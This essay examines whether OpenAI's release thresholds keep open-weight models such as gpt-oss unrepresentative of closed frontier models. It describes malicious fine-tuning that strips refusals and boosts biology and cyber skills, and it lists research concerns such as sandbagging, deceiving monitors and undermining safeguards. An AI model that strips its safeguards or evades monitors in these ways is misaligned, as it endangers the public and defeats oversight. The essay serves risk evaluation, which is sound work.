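# Do safety thresholds for release make open models unrepresentative of closed frontier models?

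## What are open sibling models and release thresholds, and what is the objection?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers adjusted during training, are published so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. Several large AI developers keep the weights of their flagship, their most capable model, private and offer access to it only through their own products and a programming interface. Some also publish the weights of a smaller or weaker model that they built with related methods. Such a model is an open sibling of the flagship.

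Outside researchers often study an open sibling as a proxy for the flagship, which they cannot study as freely. But developers test a model for dangerous capabilities before they publish its weights, and they withhold the weights if it scores too high. The objection is that this check keeps outside researchers from studying the models whose safety matters most.

### What researchers can do with open weights

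A user of a closed model sees only the text that goes in and comes out, while a researcher who has the weights can also inspect what happens in between. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word). OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b has 36 layers, and the main channel between them carries 2,880 numbers per token. A researcher can record all of these, train a detector to find a pattern associated with lying, for example, or change some of the numbers and see how the output changes. OpenAI does something similar with its own closed models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's new monitoring system, whose first stage is a set of detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token it produces. People outside OpenAI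 cannot build or check such detectors for its closed models because they cannot read the activations.

Open weights also let researchers retrain a model. They can remove its refusals, or deliberately train an unwanted behavior into it and then test whether a safety method detects that behavior. Developers of closed models sometimes sell a limited form of retraining, but they set the terms and apply their own filters.

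Open weights also let other researchers repeat an experiment on the same model. A developer can update or retire a hosted model at any time, which makes experiments on the old version impossible to repeat. Downloaded weights don't change, so a second laboratory can run them with the same settings and should get the same result, apart from small numerical differences between machines.

### gpt-oss

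OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025 under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has 116.8 billion parameters and the smaller 20.9 billion. Both are "mixture-of-experts" models, in which a router in each layer sends each token to four of many parallel blocks (128 in the larger model, 32 in the smaller). As a result, each token uses only 5.1 billion parameters in the larger model and 3.6 billion in the smaller. The larger model fits on a single graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory and the smaller runs in 16 gigabytes, so a university group could run either. Both models expose their full chain of thought, the text in which a reasoning model works through a problem before it answers.

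The gpt-oss models are siblings of OpenAI's closed models mostly because of how they were trained. After training them on trillions of tokens of text, OpenAI trained them further with reinforcement learning techniques similar to those it had used for o3, one of its closed reasoning models. The company says this is why gpt-oss has a similar "personality" to the models in ChatGPT. The open models also share a vocabulary of tokens with GPT-4o and o4-mini, and they follow the same ranking of instructions, in which system messages outrank developer messages, which outrank user messages. A researcher who finds an odd behaviour in gpt-oss therefore has some reason to suspect it in OpenAI's closed models too.

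gpt-oss-120b resembles OpenAI's closed models less closely in capability. It did better than o3-mini and came close to o4-mini, two of OpenAI's smaller closed models, on the company's main benchmarks. It averaged 81.3% on a test of general knowledge in 14 languages, against 85.2% for o4-mini and 88.8% for o3, and it nearly matched o3 on questions about health. So the open model was already somewhat behind at release, by an amount that varied by subject.

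### The thresholds

OpenAI screened gpt-oss under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a policy for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding what safeguards they require. The policy concerns "severe harm", meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Its three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. To count as a Tracked Category, a capability must create a risk that is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy.

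Each category has two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of the policy's second version, explains the difference briefly: a High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a Critical capability could introduce new ones without precedent. In plain words, the definitions come to this:

| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
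|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat; or, connected to tools and equipment, it completes the whole process of making a regulated or new biological threat without human intervention. |
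| Cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for instance by carrying out whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities. | With tools, the model finds unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and builds working exploits for them without human intervention; or it devises and executes new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal. |
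| AI self-improvement | The model helps as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, if every OpenAI researcher had one as an assistant, compared with 2024. | The model fully automates AI research. The signs would be a superhuman research-scientist agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months. |

The thresholds describe what a model can do, not its propensity, meaning what it tends to do unprompted. A perfectly obedient model could therefore be above High, and a deceitful one could be below it if it were incompetent.

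OpenAI also keeps a list of Research Categories, which it thinks could lead to severe harm but whose risks it considers too poorly understood, or too indirect, to set High or Critical thresholds for. These include long-range autonomy, sandbagging (doing worse on a safety test than under real conditions) and undermining safeguards. The policy's extra precautions for autonomy and undermining safeguards apply only once a model has reached High or Critical in a Tracked Category. This matters for the objection because much safety research concerns these behaviours, and the screening measures them at most indirectly.

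### Why High works as a release threshold

When a model reaches High in the biological or cyber category, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it deploys the model externally. (At Critical, it requires safeguards even during development, and the policy calls for a halt until OpenAI has specified which safeguards would suffice.) The requirement at High therefore applies to external deployment of any kind. It is demanding for a hosted model, but a developer can meet it.

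It is hard to see how a developer could safeguard published weights against severe misuse. OpenAI names three broad ways to keep a malicious user from doing severe harm with a capable model: training it to refuse harmful requests and resist attempts to bypass the refusals, monitoring use and cutting off people who abuse the model, and restricting access to people the developer trusts. Once the weights are public, anyone can retrain the model until it stops refusing, the developer can't monitor use on other people's computers, and everyone has permanent access. OpenAI acknowledged in the gpt-oss model card that determined attackers could fine-tune the released models for harm, and that the company could then neither add safeguards nor withdraw access.

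OpenAI says in the framework's change log that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability". That is reasonable for a model behind an interface, but once the weights are published, low capability is nearly the only safeguard that remains. OpenAI did filter harmful content from gpt-oss's training text, especially hazardous knowledge about biosecurity, and this filtering holds up better after release than refusals do. But it works by making the model less capable, so it helps keep a model below the threshold and offers little protection once a model is above it.

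High probably rules out publication in the self-improvement category too, although there it calls only for security controls. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document on its legal obligations, lists encryption, continuous monitoring and multi-party approval among the protections for unreleased weights. It would make little sense to protect weights this way and also offer them for download.

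High is therefore a release threshold in practice, meaning a capability level at or above which a developer will not publish a model's weights. The release of gpt-oss is consistent with this, since OpenAI reported that the larger model as published was below High in all three Tracked Categories. OpenAI also retrained that model for harm to estimate the worst case, and reported that it stayed below High in biology and cybersecurity even after this malicious fine-tuning. The threshold is not quite absolute, because the policy lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer has already released a comparably dangerous model without them.

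### Which version of the framework applies

The definitions above come from version 2 of the framework, dated 15 April 2025, which appears to have still been in force in early December 2026, though OpenAI is revising it. OpenAI was applying the existing framework when its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then in development. On 18 August OpenAI wrote that it "will evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was already in progress. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated Astra the company's first Critical model in cybersecurity and still referred readers to the April 2025 announcement for the definition.

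OpenAI has since added other rules around the framework. In May 2026 it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet Californian and European law, and said the older policy "remains the foundation" for the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). For cybersecurity and biology, the newer document's second and third tiers reuse the High and Critical definitions almost word for word. It also has tiers for loss of control, which include a model's ability to deceive and to evade monitoring, but OpenAI calls most of these exploratory. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for structured, evidence-based arguments about risk before a training run continues, and mentioned a further framework in preparation to codify them. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model passes from one stage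 of development to the next. These additions mainly affect how OpenAI trains and handles its closed models. A third version of the Preparedness Framework could still raise or lower the release threshold, which would change the range of models open to outside study.

### The objection

In a hypothetical case, a research group wants to know whether a monitor that reads a model's chain of thought would catch the model preparing a cyberattack. The group cannot retrain OpenAI's flagship model to misbehave, so it retrains gpt-oss-120b. The monitor catches nearly every attempt, and the group concludes that monitors of this kind work. A critic replies that OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b only because the model could not mount a serious attack, so the result does not show that the monitor would catch the skilled attacker the group was worried about.

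Generalised, the critic's argument has five premises:

1. Developers publish an open sibling only if they judge it to be below the release threshold.
2. That judgement is accurate.
3. Flagships are above the threshold.
4. The safety findings that matter most concern models above the threshold.
5. Researchers cannot infer those findings from models below the threshold.

If all five premises hold, even careful work on open siblings cannot supply the most important findings about flagships. Later sections test these premises, starting with the evidence behind OpenAI's judgement of gpt-oss.

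The argument claims more than that open models are weaker than closed ones. Everyone who works with them knows that. An ordinary lag is also less of a problem than it looks, since this year's open model may match last year's flagship, and a patient researcher need only wait. A release threshold takes away that comfort. Two of the three High definitions have a fixed date in them: the help a novice gets counts against the tools of 2021, and the help a researcher gets counts against 2024. As flagships improve, those lines stay where they are. Open siblings can approach them and then, if the rule holds, must stop. (The cyber definition is less rigid, because what counts as a "reasonably hardened" target may get harder to attack as defences improve.)

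If Premise 2 is false and a developer has published a model above the threshold, the public is less safe, but the model is a better proxy because it has the capabilities researchers wanted to study. This is a real possibility, since OpenAI itself treats any one-off attempt to bring out a model's full capability as a lower bound on what others may later get from it.

Whether premise 3 is true depends on the date. According to OpenAI, even its most advanced models in April 2025 were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity, with or without safeguards. At that time, the threshold did not separate gpt-oss's predecessors from any model OpenAI had deployed. That is no longer true, because Astra is at Critical in cybersecurity.

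The argument depends mostly on premise 5. The first three premises establish a gap between the models outsiders can inspect and the models they want to understand, and the fourth is that this gap is in an important place. Evidence could still carry across it. Scientists often use what they can study to learn about what they can't, and sometimes this is justified. Whether it is justified here depends on the finding. A result about how a model represents grammar may have little to do with its skill at cyberattacks, and could carry over to a flagship well above High. The monitor's success in the invented case, however, depended directly on the attacker's skill.

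## How did OpenAI decide that gpt-oss was below its thresholds?

Before publishing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested whether the model could reach High in a Tracked Category, either as published or after an attacker had retrained it. It also assessed whether the release would add much to what people could already do with other open-weight models. The model card gives the company's conclusions. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), by five OpenAI employees, describes the testing in more detail. They retrained the model for harmful uses and measured how capable it became.

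OpenAI ran most of the tests and judged the results itself. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, took part in the biology testing.

### Tests of the published model

OpenAI ran automated tests on gpt-oss-120b, as users would download it, in all three Tracked Categories. It concentrated on the larger model because gpt-oss-20b is less capable, and so should also be below the thresholds if gpt-oss-120b is.

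OpenAI compared the model's test scores with "indicative thresholds", which are results that would suggest High capability, because no test measures High capability directly. In biology, for example, High depends on how much a model would help a novice create a real threat, but the tests mostly score a model's answers to questions. OpenAI reports that the published model scored below the indicative thresholds in all three categories.

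OpenAI did no malicious fine-tuning for AI self-improvement. The model card covers three kinds of task: fixing real faults in open-source software, reproducing code changes made by OpenAI's own staff, and rebuilding published AI research from scratch. gpt-oss-120b was not far behind the closed models on the first two. In OpenAI's general benchmark results, it fixed 62.4% of the software faults in the SWE-bench Verified test, against 68.1% for o4-mini and 69.1% for o3. It came two points below o4-mini on the staff's code changes. But OpenAI considered its closed models well below High in this category, so a score close to theirs was not a concern. Wallace and colleagues also doubted that more training would help much, because gpt-oss's ordinary training had already included many software and research tasks.

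In biology, a test of the published model is a poor guide to what an attacker could get out of it. gpt-oss-120b scored zero on a set of long written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer them, so the score doesn't measure its capability.

### The assumed attacker

OpenAI therefore tested what an attacker could achieve by retraining the model in biology and cybersecurity, the two categories where it thought retraining could plausibly raise the model to High. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a large computing budget, for example seven figures in US dollars. They also assumed that this attacker could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Anyone who could would have little need for OpenAI's weights.

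The two kinds of attacker differ less in computing budget than one might expect. OpenAI's training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors. At an assumed two dollars an hour, that is 4.2 million dollars, which is also a seven-figure sum. The assumed attacker is probably limited more by a lack of expertise and data, and by the cost of the experiments that precede a successful run.

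The exercise also assumed a capable attacker. OpenAI used the in-house training system behind its o-series reasoning models and assembled some datasets that a novice would probably lack the expertise to build. This makes sense for a worst-case estimate, because if OpenAI's own specialists could not push the model to High, a less skilled group with similar methods probably couldn't either.

### What malicious fine-tuning involved

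Wallace and colleagues retrained the model in two steps. They first removed its refusals with an extra round of reinforcement learning, in which the model produced answers and the training rewarded those that complied with unsafe requests. The refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its performance on general benchmarks. This step was familiar, since other people had already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

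OpenAI then trained separate versions of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, two fields where its abilities could be dangerous. It trained the biology version on specialist material and also to use a web browser better, because it had found that browsing considerably raised earlier models' scores on biology tests. It trained the cybersecurity version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, exercises in which a player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable program or system to recover hidden text. OpenAI published only an outline of the process and did not release the retrained weights.

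### Biology: strong on knowledge, weak on failed experiments

OpenAI compared the models with human experts on five main tests. In the table, an 80th-percentile expert is one who did better than about four in five of the experts tested.

| Test | Task | Human baseline | Retrained gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Write detailed answers about the five stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% (approximate expert score) | Above |
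| Tacit Knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions on things that people mostly learn by doing the work | 80% (consensus of experts); 63% (80th-percentile expert) | Between the two |
| Virology troubleshooting | Work out what went wrong in a virology experiment | 40% (average) | Above |
| ProtocolQA | Correct an error in a published laboratory procedure, given the failed result | 54% (see below); 42% (median expert) | Below both |
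| TroubleshootingBench | Do the same for unpublished procedures from experts' own laboratories | 36.4% (80th-percentile expert) | Below |

The retrained model knew a lot, but it was bad at working out why an experiment had failed. Wallace and colleagues noticed this early and built extra training data for that skill, but the model still fell short of the experts. If they hadn't trained the skill, an attacker might have been able to improve the model easily by doing so.

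The model card describes the 54% baseline on ProtocolQA as the experts' consensus score, while the paper describes it as the score of an 80th-percentile expert. The difference doesn't affect the result, because the model also scored below the median expert's 42%.

OpenAI published the models' own scores as charts. Papernotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an unofficial and apparently machine-written summary, lists numbers that give a rough idea of the gaps. It puts the retrained model at 28.2% and o3 at 39.2% on ProtocolQA, 25.7% and 32.2% on TroubleshootingBench, and 71.5% and 72.0% on the long-form questions. It also puts gpt-oss at 26.5% on ProtocolQA before retraining, so the retraining would have added less than two points. These numbers fit the results that OpenAI describes in words, but Papernotes' Tacit Knowledge scores contradict the text of OpenAI's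 paper, so none of its figures should carry much weight.

### The comparison with o3

OpenAI also compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, which it had already judged to be below High. If the retrained model did worse than o3 on the same tests, it should be below High as well. For biology, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 without refusals, to approximate what an attacker could get from the closed model by tricking it or splitting a harmful request into harmless-looking pieces.

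The argument is strong for ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, where o3 scored higher than the retrained gpt-oss. On the other tests the two models were closer, and the paper and OpenAI's model card differ on which was better. On Tacit Knowledge, the paper puts the retrained gpt-oss one point ahead, which means little on a noisy test, whereas the card ranks o3 first. Part of the explanation may be that Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss while the card used the released one. They warn that the two sets of numbers are not exactly comparable.

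The paper and the model card describe the results of SecureBio's assessment differently. The paper reports that the retrained gpt-oss did about as well as o3, on average, on four sets of automated questions covering human pathogens, molecular biology, virology troubleshooting and rare expert knowledge. According to the model card, SecureBio found it below o3 "in overall reliability and depth". Both statements could be true, because a model can match another on short questions and still be less reliable on longer tasks. The assessment described in the card also included long-form design tasks, tasks for AI agents and manual attempts to draw out dangerous help.

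On biology knowledge, the retrained gpt-oss was roughly level with o3, which OpenAI considered below High. It clearly fell short only in debugging experiments, and the model card gives that as the reason it missed the indicative thresholds. The card adds that gpt-oss handles only text, which limits its use in a laboratory, where much of the evidence is visual.

An outside reviewer had recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept it, saying that it gave a unique safety signal and that removing it would leave a major gap. That seems sensible, but it also shows that the verdict depended heavily on a few imperfect measures of one skill. TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI added after the reviewers' comments, gives the verdict some further support. Its 52 procedures had not appeared online, so a model could not have memorised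 the answers, and gpt-oss fell short on it too.

The closeness to o3 mostly helps someone who wants to use gpt-oss as a proxy, because a version with its refusals removed has much of the biological knowledge of what had recently been OpenAI's leading reasoning model. But o3 was no longer the most worrying closed model. On 17 July 2025, less than three weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI published its safety report on ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks on a computer, and said it was treating that system as High in biology. So on the day gpt-oss was released as below the High threshold in biology, OpenAI was already treating one of its closed products as above it.

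### Filtering the biology data

OpenAI reused its GPT-4o filters to keep hazardous material out of the text for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. It also cut several biology-related datasets to about half their size.

To see whether cutting the biology data had mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, whose biology data had not been reduced in the same way. The two models score similarly on general tests. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, for example, OpenAI reports 80.1% for gpt-oss-120b and 81.4% for o4-mini. If the missing data had done much damage, gpt-oss should have scored lower than o4-mini on biology in particular. Wallace and colleagues used the same training data to remove o4-mini's refusals, ran the biology tests on both models, and found no clear gap.

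So the cut in biology data probably did little to keep gpt-oss below High. The comparison is rough because it involves only two models, which may differ in many other ways, and it is better evidence about the effect of halving ordinary biology data than about the effect of removing the most hazardous documents. OpenAI drew the mildly reassuring conclusion that an attacker might not gain much quickly by training gpt-oss on more biology text. It did not test this directly, and it lists restoring the filtered documents among the things that could still raise the model's capability.

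The result also suggests that gpt-oss knows about as much biology as one would expect from a small OpenAI model of that generation. If filtering had removed much of that knowledge, the model's behaviour on biological questions might not have been representative of closed models.

### Cybersecurity: little gain from retraining

In cybersecurity, OpenAI tested the retrained model on the professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, which it had kept out of training. It counted a challenge as solved if at least one of 12 attempts succeeded. OpenAI reports that the retrained model scored 3 percentage points below o3, and that retraining had improved its score by less than the statistical uncertainty. The model card describes the cyber results as comparable to o3's, while the paper points out that every version of gpt-oss scored lower. "Comparable" is probably the safer description, since tests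 like these have uncertainties of several points.

The harder test used five cyber ranges, emulated networks in which a model has to find its way around, exploit several weaknesses and chain the steps together to reach a goal. OpenAI classed four of them as easy and one as medium, and thought that a cybersecurity professional could solve them all, though it had no measurements of human performance on them. No model solved any of them without hints. The model card says that none succeeded with hints either, but the paper implies that some did.

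Wallace and colleagues reasoned that a good score on the ranges would not prove High capability, but a poor one is strong evidence that a model lacks skills it needs to carry out attacks on its own. That seems right, since a model that can't get through an easy practice network unaided is some way from automating attacks on well-defended targets.

OpenAI gives several reasons why the retraining helped so little. Even before retraining, gpt-oss never refused the cyber tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. A web browser didn't help much either. Even after training with it, the model made no attempt to browse in 74% of cases, and browsing turned up something helpful only 4% of the time. OpenAI had blocked sites that published solutions. Most failures had little to do with security knowledge and happened because the model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, ignored hints, or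 gave up on a promising approach too early.

OpenAI also trained the model to imitate successful solutions from a precursor of o3, and had it choose among several possible next steps. Neither method raised the model's score by more than four percentage points.

An attacker could also just keep trying. To estimate how far that would go, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the results, in which the share of challenges solved after k attempts is

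$$1-(1-p)^{k^{\alpha}}$$

Here p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and α (alpha) describes how much repeated attempts resemble each other. Attempts are independent when α is 1, but below 1 the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so each further attempt adds less. Setting the formula to 75% and solving for k gave an estimate of 367 attempts per challenge.

The estimate is very sensitive to α. If each attempt had a 5% chance of success (an invented figure), an attacker would need about 27 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them with α at 1, about 243 with α at 0.6, and about 730 with α at 0.5. The paper calls its method naive, and its estimate of 367 is best read as a number in the hundreds.

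Wallace and colleagues say that a well-resourced group might be able to make hundreds of attempts if it can work in private, for instance by searching open-source code for flaws. Against a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably attract attention. So the score is more reassuring about stealthy attacks on live networks than about searches for flaws in public code.

### Where the authors thought they might have fallen short

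Wallace and colleagues name several reasons their worst-case estimate might have missed the model's full capability. Their training sets were fairly small and had gaps. The cyber set, for instance, was strong on cryptography but contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. Their scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and manages its work, was also basic. Other researchers had got better results from systems that track progress and divide a task among several agents.

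The point about scaffolding weakens the cyber result more than the biology one, because losing track of time and giving up too early are failures that better scaffolding might reduce. OpenAI tested one such improvement, choosing among several next steps, and it helped only a little. In biology, OpenAI tried putting the same question to many copies of the model and taking the most common answer, which did not help.

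The paper also acknowledges that most of its tests are harmless stand-ins for dangerous work, and that some scores are uncertain by several percentage points. There may be effects that the tests did not measure. The paper does not claim to settle the risk level by itself, since OpenAI also considered likely attackers and available safeguards in its decision.

### The verdict, and the comparison with other open models

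OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviews such evidence, concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in biology or cybersecurity even after the retraining. A few outside reviewers had commented on the method beforehand, including METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they had marked as highly urgent.

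That settled whether gpt-oss was too capable to publish under OpenAI's own policy. OpenAI then had to consider how much danger the release would add beyond the models attackers could already download. This depends on what is already public, so a model well below High could still be the most dangerous open model, while one above High could add nothing if an equally dangerous model were already available. OpenAI gave this added danger more weight than in its earlier releases because it would have no useful way to intervene after publication. It looked mainly at biology, where gpt-oss was strongest.

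OpenAI at first compared the retrained gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better than R1, and the paper puts the lead at about 3 to 5 points on SecureBio's automated questions, even when R1 could browse the web. That lead might have suggested that the release would modestly advance what open models could do. Then two other Chinese developers released Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. OpenAI added both to its own comparison and found them competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. SecureBio didn't test them because it had finished its analysis before they appeared.

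gpt-oss still had some advantages. On average, the retrained version was the strongest open model in the paper's biology tests, and on TroubleshootingBench both it and the original were better than the others by a statistically significant margin. But on most tests, at least one other open model scored at or near the same level. OpenAI had not retrained any of its competitors for harm, either, so the comparison set gpt-oss at its worst against the others roughly as they came. If anything, this exaggerated how much the release would add. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might contribute a small amount of new biological capability without significantly advancing the frontier.

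The absolute test matters more for the objection because its threshold is largely independent of what competitors do. Under a purely marginal test, the limit on open siblings would rise whenever another developer published a stronger model. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on a marginal test alone because a series of releases could bring open models to High or Critical without any single step looking large.

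OpenAI then released the weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, published the same day, says that its results "contributed to our decision to release the model". The abstract of the later conference version says only that the results led Wallace and colleagues to believe that the new harm from the release was limited.

OpenAI's researchers wrote that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach the High threshold. Safe releases would then probably need new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model towards particular tasks, and more investment in society's defences against biological and cyber threats.

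## How much does passing the test guarantee about a released model?

The objection assumes that OpenAI publishes only models it judges to be below High (premise 1) and that these judgements are accurate (premise 2). Even if both are true, passing shows only that a model's capabilities are limited in the areas OpenAI tested, and only as far as the tests could measure them at the time.

### What a pass leaves open

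A model could pass and still be at almost any level on the following:

| Property | How OpenAI treats it |
|---|---|
| Undermining safeguards, for instance by deception, colluding with a supervising model or planting flaws in safeguard code | Research Category |
| Sandbagging | Research Category; testers should overcome it or assume a conservative upper bound on the model's real ability |
| Carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction | Research Category |
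| Surviving, copying itself and acquiring resources | Research Category, which OpenAI plans to make a Tracked Category |
| Nuclear and radiological capability | Research Category |
| Persuasion | Outside the framework |
| Accuracy and obedience in ordinary use | Outside the framework; OpenAI measures them but sets no threshold |

Until April 2025, OpenAI's framework also tracked persuasion, nuclear and radiological risks, and a broad category called Model Autonomy. OpenAI then published version 2, less than four months before it released gpt-oss. It dropped persuasion because the risk did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm, and kept only self-improvement from Model Autonomy as a Tracked Category. Under the earlier rules, OpenAI would have had to screen gpt-oss for more risks.

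The thresholds' narrow scope mostly helps anyone who wants to use a released model as a proxy for closed frontier models. The thresholds give OpenAI no reason to withhold a model for being good at deception, unless the same skill also brings it to High in biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement.

These abilities overlap. When the retrained gpt-oss failed at cybersecurity, Wallace and colleagues mostly blamed general weaknesses, such as poor time management and clumsy tool use. A model with those weaknesses would probably also be bad at a long deception. If it got much better at long tasks, it might well reach High in cybersecurity. So the cyber threshold probably limits some of the abilities in the table indirectly, though it is unclear how tightly.

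The thresholds constrain ordinary behaviour much less. In OpenAI's tests without web access, gpt-oss-120b answered 49% of a set of questions about people incorrectly, against 36% for o4-mini. It kept its system message secret from users who tried to extract it in 83% of cases, against 99% for o4-mini, but it resisted known jailbreaks about equally well. None of these results counts towards the High threshold. OpenAI expected the factual errors, since smaller models have less knowledge, but had no full explanation for the weaker protection of system messages. A developer's open model can therefore be unrepresentative of its closed models for reasons unrelated to the screening.

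Testing is uneven even within the Tracked Categories. The framework recommends fine-tuning a model during testing if the developer plans to release its weights. However, gpt-oss passed in self-improvement on tests of the published version alone, because OpenAI did not think retraining could bring it to High in that category. The evidence on chemical weapons is indirect, because OpenAI prioritises biological tests and uses them as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category.

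OpenAI has since begun to define levels of deceptive ability. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* puts a model in the second tier for loss of control if it roughly matches an expert on complex, sustained tasks and can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its chain of thought. That tier is still exploratory, and the framework covers only models that meet legal definitions based partly on training compute, so a small open model from the same family as a covered one could fall outside it. If OpenAI ever required models to stay below such a tier before it published their weights, the screening would select directly against models that are skilled at deception.

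### METR's review of the method

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its malicious fine-tuning. METR published its own account in October 2025. OpenAI treated a recommendation as in scope only if it concerned better elicitation or additional tests, was relevant to catastrophic risk, and could be carried out within 14 business days with data OpenAI could obtain.

OpenAI first tried the method on o4-mini. The material METR first received included a draft of the paper, details of the training data, and transcripts from the maliciously fine-tuned o4-mini. METR's recommendations were therefore about how to run the experiment on gpt-oss, and METR later checked the published paper to see how OpenAI had responded to them.

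METR made 17 recommendations, marked 6 as highly urgent, and considers that OpenAI carried out 5 of those 6. An early version of ProtocolQA, which tests whether models can repair published laboratory procedures, had overstated how well models did, so OpenAI corrected it and retested every model. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss on data more similar to that test, specified what resources it assumed an attacker would have, and reported more about refusals and the effect of extra computation.

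The published counts don't quite agree. METR reports that OpenAI claimed to have adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations, but METR's own table shows 8. The model card lists 22 recommendations from all the reviewers, 12 of them urgent, with 11 adopted. Since METR made 17 recommendations, 6 of them urgent, the other reviewers would have made 5 recommendations but 6 urgent ones, which is impossible. OpenAI may have merged recommendations that overlapped. The differences are small and don't affect the main finding.

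The sixth urgent recommendation matters more. METR asked for clear criteria, with reasons, for classifying a model as High, and thinks OpenAI only partly provided them. METR had noticed that o3 already beat the expert baselines on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. Unless a model has to beat the experts on all four, in which case ProtocolQA alone kept o3 below High, o3 should already have been classified as High. OpenAI explained why it used ProtocolQA but did not publish which baselines a model would have to exceed.

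OpenAI first answered that it decides holistically, looking at test results, threat models, available safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the matter again after the paper came out, OpenAI replied that it has "internal pre-registered thresholds" for High in biology and chemistry, but it did not tell METR what they are, why it chose them, or how it registered them.

METR answered that pre-registration can be done well or badly. It thinks a developer should ideally publish its thresholds and keep them unchanged from one model to the next. METR recognises that this is difficult when new tests keep appearing, so it suggests as a compromise that the developer share each update with the public or outside reviewers before running any evaluation that depends on it.

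Pre-registration is meant to stop anyone from changing the threshold after seeing the score. It reassures outsiders only if one of them can check the earlier record, and METR could not. Even a published threshold might not determine the outcome, because the framework lets OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group weigh other evidence against the test results.

METR wrote its account under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve it before publication. METR says its conclusions did not change, but it removed one passage from its discussion of the criteria for High. The passage was about differences between the published paper and an earlier draft, and OpenAI asked METR to remove it because OpenAI treats such drafts as confidential.

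The review is fairly good evidence that OpenAI seriously tried to bring out the model's dangerous capabilities. It is much weaker evidence that the model scored below High, because OpenAI has not told anyone outside the company what scores on those tests would count as High.

### How likely is it that gpt-oss was above the line?

When gpt-oss came out, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought there was about a 25% chance that the model would, in retrospect, count as High in biology, and about a 35% chance that o3 would.

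Greenblatt's main reason was that gpt-oss seemed nearly as capable as o3 or o4-mini, and he did not think OpenAI's tests ruled out High for a model at that level. He also doubted that filtering the biology data had much effect, because gpt-oss did not seem clearly worse on any biology task, including virology troubleshooting, where he would have hoped to see a difference. But he gave a 40% chance that the filtering mattered a lot. He considered the elicitation reasonable for a low or moderate effort, and tentatively supported the release.

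These are one person's judgements, but they show a limit to OpenAI's comparison with o3. If gpt-oss could be High only if o3 was too, Greenblatt's numbers imply about a 71% chance (25 divided by 35) that gpt-oss was High, given that o3 was. So most of the reassurance from "gpt-oss is no more capable than o3" depends on OpenAI having been right that o3 wasn't High.

Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect criteria, because test scores are noisy. Let m be a model's measured score, T the threshold, and s the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in the measurement. If the errors follow a normal distribution and there is no other information about the model, the chance that its true score is above the threshold is

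$$P = 1-\Phi\left(\frac{T-m}{s}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a model that measures half a standard error below the threshold, this is 1 − Φ(0.5), or about 31%. At one standard error below, the chance is 16%, and at two it is 2%.

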